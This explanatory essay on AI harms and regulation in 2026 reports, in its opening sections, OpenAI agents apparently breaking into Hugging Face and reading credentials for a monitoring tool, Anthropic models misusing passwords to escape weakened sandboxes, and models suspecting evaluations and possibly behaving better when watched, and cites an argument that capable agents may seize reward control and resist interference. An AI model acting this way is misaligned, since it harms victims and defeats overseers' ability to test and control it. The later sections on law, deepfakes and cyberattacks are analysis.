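| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI confirmed days later that its agents were responsible |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic and the partner that built the tests | Anthropic searched its own records |
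| British government test | The UK AI Security Institute, using Anthropic's model | The institute published a report |

Hugging Face suspected an AI agent but did not know whose it was, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and it made the connection the next day, while Stanciuc reports that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In Anthropic's first three incidents, two of the victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and it had not yet reached the third. Identifying whose AI was responsible therefore depended heavily on companies keeping records and choosing to disclose what they found. A less honest company could have deleted its records, leaving its victims without knowing who was responsible.

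Lawsuits over what AI agents do have at least had a defendant to name. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, describes a suit by a public interest law group, which alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the intrusion knowingly or through wilful blindness and wants a court order against any repeat. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. California also wants a court order, along with fines of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so losses of control, the fines would total about $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. They would be far larger if the court counted every customer whom the company allegedly misled about its testing.

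The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers what happened. If it does not, legislators can amend it to do so, because they know which companies run these tests.

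### Tests that a model may recognise

Anthropic has also measured how often its models misuse passwords or files from outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that the company had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

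Training may explain that result, but so may greater awareness of being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation accounts for newer models' better behavior.

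Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model suspects a test 96 percent of the time and misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect one. A measured rate of 3.1 percent would then come entirely from the other 4 percent of cases, so the model would misbehave in about 78 percent of those. If suspicion made no difference, the rate in real use would also be 3.1 percent. The 78 percent figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the 96 and 3.1 percent figures come from different tests and a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Another result gives some support to training as the explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 voices suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but misbehaved at almost the same rate, 3.3 percent. The models also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

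### Agent or tool?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued that if an agent learns to earn a reward over a long period and is capable enough, it might earn more by seizing control of the reward than by doing what its makers wanted. It would then have a reason to stop people from interfering. Testing such an agent would be dangerous if it had real power, and might reveal nothing if it did not, because the agent could recognise the test and behave well. The researchers therefore wanted governments to forbid developers from building such agents and to control the resources needed to build them.

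The events of 2026 make the argument about testing more convincing. The British test with internet access harmed real people, and models now often suspect they are being tested. But OpenAI's agents were looking for exam answers, not lasting control over people, so the incidents don't confirm the rest of the argument.

*Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, compares AI agents with human agents such as brokers. A client knows less than his broker, gives him discretion and has to worry about his loyalty. Clients manage these problems with commissions, monitoring and the threat of a lawsuit. Kolt doubts that these methods will work for software that makes decisions very fast, on a huge scale and in ways people cannot interpret. He wants new technical and legal systems that make agents' actions visible and settle who is liable for them. The Hugging Face attack supports his emphasis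 on visibility, because one OpenAI team had seen warning signs that the people leading the company's security response did not understand until later.

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions even when a user orders them. Agents could have legal duties in this sense without having legal rights. Such refusals would directly address the forged letters. But one of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and the group still went ahead, so agents would need more than knowledge of the law. They would also need a way to handle doubtful cases, because many laws are vague and even judges can disagree about when a kit becomes a gun.

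Other scholars regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, that needs no special treatment as an agent. They expect even advanced systems to remain tools that people and organisations control through audits, monitoring and limits on access. They consider a catastrophe caused by misbehaving AI speculative, and think drastic restrictions would do more harm than good. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that earlier tools helped people to act, whereas AI can act on the world itself and may decide what to do with little human input.

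Much about the July attack fits the view of AI as a tool. OpenAI set the task, owned the computers and eventually stopped the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune that constantly monitoring an agent's records is elementary, so better management might well have prevented the attack. But Axios reports that the agents could read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An organisation cannot rely on its controls if the system it supervises can gain access to them.

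Agency was medium in Anthropic's incidents, because people had set the goal and could have supervised the runs but failed to. Agency was high in OpenAI's incidents, because the agents took actions that nobody had chosen and worked around the controls. Liability could still influence OpenAI, which can change how it trains and tests its models or stop running them. Liability would have much less effect if an agent ran on computers that no identifiable person or company controlled.

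## Do the four criteria sort past technologies correctly?

All the scores are judgments. Car crashes, social media, DNA synthesis and 3D-printed guns have long enough records for us to compare their scores with what happened, but the AI agents of 2026 are too recent to show whether a high score on agency predicts lasting trouble.

| Harm | Speed | Irreversibility | Attribution | Agency | What the scores predict | What happened |
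|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in car crashes | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Every ordinary institution can help | US deaths per mile fell 93 percent from 1923 to 2023 |
| Damage to teenagers' mental health from social media | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Institutions act late and at great expense | The first jury verdict on addiction came in 2026, 22 years after Facebook opened |
| A deliberate epidemic made with synthetic DNA | Medium | High | High | Low | Courts and insurers fail, but rules made in advance can help | No known attack; the US screening policy takes full effect in October 2027 |
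| Printed guns reaching people who may not own them | Medium | High | High | Low | The same as for DNA | The files still circulate, but the guns probably account for a small share of gun homicides |

DNA synthesis's medium score for speed is the most doubtful. Congress has had more than twenty years to require screening, so a reasonable person could score speed as low. A low score would predict that a legislature could act in time, which would make the delay look even more like neglect.

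The predictions are roughly right, but the harms in the last two rows have identical scores, even though an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people and a person with a printed gun can kill a few.

### Three harder cases

Three other technologies put more strain on the criteria.

| Harm | Speed | Irreversibility | Attribution | Agency | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss from industrial chemicals | Low | High | High | Low | A 1987 treaty and its later amendments ended nearly all production |
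| Criminals hiding messages with encryption | High | High | Medium | Low | The United States lifted most export controls in 2000, and the harm stayed small for over a decade |
| Disruption by internet worms | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Defences improved after 2003, but worms later returned in new forms |

**Ozone.** In 1974, two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used for decades in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, and no patient could trace a skin cancer to a particular spray can. Courts could do little, but governments had time to legislate.

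*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support a treaty. By the 1980s DuPont earned little from CFCs. It had identified possible substitutes, but they would cost five to ten times as much, and customers would not pay that while CFCs remained available. International limits would create a market for the substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which alarmed the public, and DuPont backed limits the next year. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50 percent cut in production, and governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990.

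The treaty has since halted 99 percent of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives approximate recovery dates of 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 for most of the world. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) attribute slower recovery to emissions of chemicals that the treaty exempts because factories use them to make other products.

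Carbon dioxide from exhaust has the same four scores as CFCs, but global emissions are far higher than in 1987. The criteria correctly predict that courts will fail in both cases, but they can't explain why legislation worked so much better for CFCs.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1976 researchers found a way for strangers to exchange secret messages. American officials then feared that criminals and foreign governments would hide from investigators. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of each key. The plan collapsed in 1994 after a computer scientist found a flaw in it.

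The government also restricted exports of strong encryption, which it classed as a munition until 1996. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes an engineer who learned in 1994 that he could freely send a cryptography book abroad, but not a disk containing the same code. By 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products. That September, the White House announced it would drop most of the controls, and the new rules appeared in January 2000.

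The officials' fear looked baseless for years, but recent data support it. The Mercatus Center's *Going Dark?* (2016) counts 32,539 wiretap orders between 2001 and 2014, of which encryption defeated only 15. In 2025, encryption defeated 486 of 1,735, or 28 percent, according to the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Both counts omit cases in which investigators expected encryption and never asked for a wiretap. How serious the harm looks therefore depends on the year one examines. Lifting the controls was probably still right, because foreign suppliers had already made them ineffective and encryption now protects online banking and medical records.

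**Worms.** In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*). No court or agency could have stopped it in that time. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many people had not installed it. Mikko (2013) recalls in *One Decade Ago* that the usual version of Windows had no firewall switched on and did not update itself.

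Microsoft changed both settings in 2004. The company claimed that 200 million customers were soon installing fixes automatically (Naraine, 2005, *Sasser*). Better emergency planning had already shortened recovery from 38 days after the Blaster worm of August 2003 to five days after Sasser in May 2004. A quiet year followed, but outside experts doubted that Microsoft deserved the credit. One of them, Marc Maiffret, argued that criminals had little use for large worms, because an outbreak prompts people to install fixes.

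The doubters were partly right. Defences against the worms of 2003 clearly improved, but attackers found other weak points. In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began spreading through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before, and it infected 11 million computers, according to *2001-2013* (2015). *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) explains that in 2016 Mirai took over cheap internet-connected devices that were hard to update. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, describes a worm that steals software developers' credentials and uses them to infect the code they publish.

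The criteria correctly predict that agencies and legislatures would be too slow to control computer worms. However, much of the improvement came from a company changing its own product, so an extraordinary intervention was not the only thing that could help.

### What do the criteria leave out?

Whether a technology has a chokepoint explains more of these outcomes than any other factor missing from the four criteria. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, and Microsoft could change the default settings on most of the world's personal computers. There are also few carmakers and large social networks. But hundreds of companies sold encryption, and millions of people own 3D printers. Control has worked at least partly for the harms with a chokepoint and poorly for encryption and 3D-printed guns. DNA synthesis fits this pattern less well, because governments left its chokepoint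 largely unused for twenty years.

The criterion of **a cheap substitute** helps distinguish CFCs from carbon dioxide. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 of coolant. A coolant that costs ten times as much adds $18, or less than 4 percent, to the price. Fuel is a much larger share of the cost of driving or making steel, so a costly alternative meets more resistance. The criterion explains little about guns or encryption, because criminals want the same property that makes the technology dangerous.

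The size of the worst case distinguishes an epidemic from a printed gun, which could do far less harm. It also helps explain why the United States could tolerate giving up its controls on encryption, since an unreadable wiretap usually damages one investigation. This factor shows how much a failure of control would matter, but it does not predict whether control will succeed.

For worms, the balance between attack and defence matters most. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that programs for finding software flaws have been freely available for years. Attackers could use them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to the systems they were testing. They accept that worms completely upset the balance for a short time, and that government action might have reduced the damage. The balance is therefore hard to judge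 while a technology is new, when governments most need to know it.

Political will is difficult to test because people usually infer it from whether the government acted. A better test would measure something visible beforehand, such as whether large companies would gain from a rule. DuPont expected to gain from limits on CFCs, and governments adopted them. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the plan for government access to encryption keys failed mainly because industry persuaded officials that the plan would hold back American technology companies. But major DNA suppliers have asked Congress for mandatory screening and still do not have it, so corporate support is not enough.

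### Adding scores or looking for an extreme

Suppose low scores count as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2. Car crashes total 1 and lead from petrol totals 3. Social media, ozone loss and worms total 4, while DNA synthesis, guns and encryption total 5. One possible rule is that ordinary regulation will fail when the total is 4 or more. Another is that it will fail when any score is high.

The two rules give opposite predictions for lead and social media. Lead totals only 3 but scores high on attribution, so ordinary regulation should succeed if the scores are added and fail if one high score is decisive. An agency greatly reduced lead, so adding gives the right answer. Social media totals 4 without a high score, so adding predicts that ordinary regulation will fail and the high-score rule predicts that it will succeed. Institutions have begun to restrain social media, though late, so the high-score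 rule is right in this case.

If the threshold were raised to 5, adding the scores would classify both cases correctly. But carbon dioxide, with a total of 4, would then count as a harm that ordinary regulation can handle, and ordinary regulation has not yet handled it. With so few cases, it is also easy to find a threshold that fits most of them.

A better method is to check which institutions can still act, as regulators could with lead and can with synthetic DNA. Encryption is the closest case to one where no institution could act, because it spread too fast for new rules and nobody could withdraw the software afterwards. But society could tolerate this loss of control. A government therefore has to ask both whether any institution can control a harm and how bad the harm would be if none could.

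### Why past cases prove little

Four criteria with three levels each allow 81 combinations of scores. The seven harms in the two tables cover only six, because DNA synthesis and guns have the same scores. None of the seven scores high on agency, so they provide no evidence about the criterion that matters most for AI agents.

The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion. *Law Proofing the Future* supports its case for restraint with past scares over novels, comic books and video games. Someone who started with leaded petrol and CFCs would conclude that governments wait too long. Hindsight affects the scores as well. Ozone loss scores high on irreversibility because nobody could remove the CFCs already in the air, but a person who knows the ozone layer is recovering might score it medium.

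Disasters that have not happened are even harder to learn from. There has been no known attack with a synthetic virus in the 24 years since scientists announced that they had made poliovirus. This could mean that screening works, that few people want to attempt an attack, or that the world has been lucky. If the chance of an attack had been 12 percent a year, the probability of 24 years without one would be 0.88^24, or about 5 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk much above 12 percent, but it cannot distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 1 in 10,000, a difference that matters greatly when an epidemic could kill millions.

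A fairer test would use documents written before anyone knew the outcome. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), for example, was published more than three years before the United States lifted its main export controls on encryption. Researchers could draw 50 technologies at random from the reports of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technology until 1995. A random draw would include many that caused no well-known harm. Several people would separately score each technology on the four criteria, using only papers from the time, and the researchers would check how often the scorers agreed. The researchers would also decide in advance what counts as a failure of ordinary regulation, such as a harm that is still growing twenty years later.

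The criteria would then have to do better than always predicting that ordinary regulation will succeed. If it failed for 5 of the 50 technologies, that prediction would be right 90 percent of the time. The criteria would be useful only if they picked out most of the five without many false alarms.

The scorers should also use the same papers to rate the missing factors, which may have looked different at the time. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the ozone loss predicted in scientific reports fell from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent in 1982 and 1983, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Anyone scoring CFCs in 1984, a year before scientists announced the ozone hole, would probably have expected mild damage and no affordable replacement.

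## Which AI harms can courts and existing agencies still handle?

Existing law covers many cases in which people use AI to commit old wrongs. Employers rejected older workers, swindlers pretended to be relatives in trouble, and former partners published intimate photographs long before they could use AI to do so. Legislatures have filled some of the gaps in the law, which has also begun to cover newer injuries that people blame on chatbots.

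### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Many employers use software to rank or reject job applications before a person reads them. If the software learned from past hiring decisions, it may repeat the prejudice in them. US law forbids discrimination by race, age or disability, and an employer may have to justify a test that rejects far more members of one group even if nobody intended that result. Federal agencies have long used the rule of thumb that a pass rate below 80 percent of another group's suggests discrimination. Software that passes 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants falls below that threshold, because the second rate is only 70 percent of the first.

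The leading case is against Workday, which supplies such software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, first sued in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday was not hiring for itself, but in 2024 the judge allowed Mobley to sue it as an agent of the employers. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

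A lending case was resolved more quickly. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims, including one that its AI model treated Black and Hispanic applicants unfairly. American lenders must tell rejected borrowers the main reasons for the decision, even when an algorithm made it. Job applicants have no general right to an explanation, so many victims of biased hiring software will never suspect bias.

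In one respect, hiring software is easier for a court to examine than a manager's interviews, because an expert can run the same applications through the program again with the ages changed. The larger obstacle in the United States may be political. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended discrimination, though states and private plaintiffs can still bring them.

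### Chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after sexualised conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) lists the claims in this and similar cases as negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, all of which are much older than chatbots. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but in May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground.

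In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and other families, without disclosing terms or admitting liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats, so the lawsuits probably helped change the product before any jury heard them.

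The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. A California court grouped twelve of them in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Thirteen more complaints followed on two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). That approach resembles the states' case against Meta, and it may not require them to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death.

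The families will find it hard to prove causation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations that week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have done others good. However, a family often has a full transcript of what the product told the victim, which families suing over social media usually lack.

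Courts will also have to decide what OpenAI could have foreseen. A woman has sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company responded that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million on the instructions of colleagues in a video call, all of whom were deepfakes. Ordinary fraud law covers this kind of theft however the thief is disguised, but it helps only if the police can find the thief.

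The best-known prosecution over a cloned voice arose from calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in January 2024, in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI-generated voices. It fined Steven Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million, and the telephone company that carried them paid $1 million. A state jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025. The agency could act quickly because it already had the authority and could trace the calls through a telephone company.

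Most fraudsters are harder to find than a political consultant, and many work from abroad. The FBI received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, and nobody knows how many of them involved a cloned voice. A government can still act through the businesses that move the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer to a fraudster. The victim does not have to identify the thief. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to look for suspicious accounts. The rule burdens firms that did not commit the fraud, which is one feature of an extraordinary intervention.

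### Sexual images made without consent

Anyone with a few photographs of a person can use AI to produce realistic sexual images of them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of a person without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. It also gave websites a year to set up a removal process. A platform must delete an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

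James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. He harassed at least six women, sent one victim's co-workers a fake video of her with her father, and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

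That sentence is weak evidence of whether the act itself deters people. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and the act allows at most two years in prison for publishing a fake image of an adult. Most of his harassment took place before the act became law.

The act's duties for platforms are newer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began enforcing them on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). It has also sent warning letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which alter photographs to make people look naked, because the companies appeared to give victims no way to request removal of the images (FTC).

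### What the four harms have in common

| Harm | Speed of diffusion | Irreversibility | Attribution | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring and lending | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Injuries linked to chatbots | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Fraud with cloned voices or faces | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Sexual images made without consent | Medium | High | Medium | Low |

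Chatbots score medium on agency, as social media does, because the software composes each reply but the company sets the software's goals. Like the files for 3D-printed guns, sexual images score high on irreversibility because nobody can recall every copy. Nor can anyone recall every copy of a freely available program that makes such images.

Courts and agencies can still control these harms despite the two high scores, because other features of the harms help them. Except in hiring, the victim usually knows about the injury and can complain. There is normally a company or user to name in the complaint, and even where a fraudster has vanished, a bank or telephone company remains. The harms also occur case by case, so institutions can learn from each injury, as they did from car crashes.

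### Who in the chain is responsible?

Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model, a second adapts it to act as a companion, and a third puts it into an app for teenagers. If the app encourages a user to hurt herself, each company can blame the other two.

Product law already deals with long supply chains. Normally a victim can sue every seller of a defective product, and the court lets the sellers sort out who finally pays. A component supplier, however, is generally liable only if its part was defective or if it played a substantial role in building the part into the dangerous product. Wang and colleagues argue that this rule assumes the part stays separate. An investigator can take the thermostat out of a burned heater and test it, but when one company adapts another's AI model, it changes the model itself, so nobody can cleanly remove those changes and examine what is left.

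Plaintiffs can also struggle to show that a harm was foreseeable. Courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes people plan by telephone, and the developer of a general-purpose model can make a similar argument. Wang and colleagues think developers should still be held responsible, since there are only a few of them and they keep control of the central parts of the system. But Wang and colleagues expect these disputes to make lawsuits longer and more expensive, which favours large companies over injured people.

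In recent cases, more than one party has been sued over the same AI harm. The families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, arguing that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google. Less helpfully, according to the Techdirt blog, Elon Musk's xAI responded to lawsuits over sexual images from its chatbot Grok by suing one of the users who had made them. The user may well be to blame, but a court could find that xAI is too.

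### Tests that do not fit

An agency would normally respond to a dangerous product with a safety test. Such tests work well for a program with one job. For example, a lender can set aside records of some past loans while building its model, use the model to predict which of those borrowers repaid, and compare the predictions with what happened. Another evaluator with the same data should get the same result.

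A general-purpose model has no single use to test. Developers often measure it with multiple-choice questions on reasoning or bias, but Wang and colleagues point out that these seldom resemble how people use the model, and that later changes to the model or its instructions can alter its behaviour. A chatbot might refuse every harmful request in a short test and still respond harmfully to a lonely teenager after months of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

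Regulators can avoid part of this problem by testing the finished app instead of the model. They can also require companies to report injuries, as they do for medicines. Both approaches find some dangers only after people have been exposed to them.

### Too many cases

AI can cause harm much faster than prosecutors can respond. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026. Many may have been legal, but if one in a thousand broke the law, that would be 3,000 cases. Experts told Michigan Public that prosecuting such cases is becoming more difficult (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026).

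Victims have to find each copy of an image and request its removal themselves, so someone whose image appears on 50 websites has to send 50 requests. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to report a site that has not removed the image after 48 hours, by which time other people may have copied it.

Governments can reach more offenders at once by acting against the service that makes the images. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized two deepfake sites with a combined 340,000 registered users, according to Daily Security Review's *DOJ Seizes CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com in First TAKE IT DOWN Act Case* (2026). If all of those users had broken the law and prosecutors charged 100 of them a year, each would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,400. xAI was able to restrict Grok's image tools within weeks of the outcry because it runs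 Grok on its own servers.

Minnesota has gone further by banning nudification technology, and xAI has sued to block the ban as unconstitutional. Techdirt condemns the apps but thinks xAI will probably win because the law is so broad.

### Is existing law enough?

In *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, Barrington (2025) argues that deepfakes, fraud and harassment are old harms at a new scale and speed. She wants governments to regulate AI as ordinary software, through product liability, safety standards and each industry's existing rules. AI that designs drugs, for example, would fall under pharmaceutical regulation. In her view, technology companies encourage the belief that AI is unprecedented because it helps them avoid responsibility.

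The best objection is that scale and speed can overwhelm an institution even when the harm is familiar. Fraud law did not change when voice cloning became cheap, but a swindler who once made 50 calls a day can now make thousands with software, while the number of detectives stays the same. Each unpunished call also makes the next one more attractive. Enforcing the old law properly may then require more investigators than any government would pay for.

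The objection is strong against relying on lawsuits and prosecutions alone. It is weaker against ordinary institutions as a whole, because these can shift duties to banks, telephone companies and AI developers, which handle millions of cases automatically. This sometimes requires a new statute. Congress had to pass the Take It Down Act because no federal crime covered publishing sexual deepfakes of adults. But updating the law after seeing harm is part of ordinary regulation, and Barrington welcomes the act despite worrying that it is too broad.

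### Lost jobs and unreliable information

Job losses are a borderline case. Suppose an accounting firm buys an AI system and hires five fewer graduates the next year. The firm has broken no law, and nobody can say which five people would have had the jobs. In March 2025 New York began asking employers who announced mass layoffs to tick a box if automation had contributed, and none did in the first few months. Such losses are therefore hard to attribute to AI, and courts can do nothing about them. But a legislature can extend unemployment benefits, pay for retraining or change taxes without knowing who lost a job to AI.

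Evidence on how quickly AI is affecting jobs was mixed at the end of 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Yale's Budget Lab found no noticeable disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. AI models have improved greatly since then, so neither finding is a reliable guide to the next few years.

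When jobs disappear slowly, legislatures have time to respond but may not act. Economists estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million U.S. jobs between 1999 and 2011, yet Congress's aid to displaced workers remained small. When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits within weeks. If AI eliminates jobs slowly, the main danger is that governments will neglect the people who lose them. If the losses are sudden, the question is whether governments can pay for aid on the scale of the pandemic response for years instead of months.

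Unreliable information is harder to define. People can sue for defamation if a chatbot generates false claims that they committed a crime, although the radio host Mark Walters lost such a case against OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025. But no court can trace a general loss of trust in news to one defendant.

The supply of AI-written text has grown quickly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified 49 unreliable AI-generated news sites by May 2023 and 1,271 two years later. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new articles on the web, but that people wrote 86 percent of the articles in Google's search results. These figures depend on detection software that makes mistakes. They suggest that AI-written text makes up a much smaller share of what readers see than of what is on the web, but they do not show whether it has made anyone worse informed.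 Legislatures can require labels on AI-generated material, but without an agreed measure of the harm, they cannot tell whether the labels work.

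## Which AI harms outrun courts and existing agencies?

Biased hiring software and deepfakes injure people one at a time, and a court or agency can usually act against some company involved. Cyberattacks, engineered epidemics and the misuse of published AI models can injure many people at once, involve no company that a court or agency can act against, or do both. The evidence is best for cyberattacks, because they happen every day.

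### Can defenders keep up with AI-found flaws?

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to break in. Researchers and software companies list the ones they find in a public catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by 13 November 2026. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

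A longer list of known flaws can be helpful, because a company can fix only the flaws it knows about. Most flaws never lead to an attack. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of the year, or 1.4 percent of the total. The share was 1.9 percent a year earlier, and it was still about 1.4 percent in November. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 percent, so these seem no more dangerous than the rest.

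A steady percentage of a growing total still means more attacks. Google's researchers, who count more narrowly, found 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At that pace the year would end with about 210, two-thirds more than the year before. The percentage is also a doubtful measure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide the number of exploited vulnerabilities by the number catalogued, because more organisations can now add entries, which lengthens the catalogue without changing the number of attacks.

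Comparing how fast attackers and defenders move is more useful. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The median time organisations took to install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). On these figures, the typical organisation still installs a fix before the first known attack, but some attackers are far quicker than the median. After an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, one group of attackers was using it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups were within seven. An organisation that took 43 days to install the fix would have been exposed to attack for over five weeks.

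Criminals have also begun using AI to find software flaws. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes a group that used a language model to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and write a program to exploit it. Google discovered the program and may have prevented its mass use.

### More discoveries than repairs

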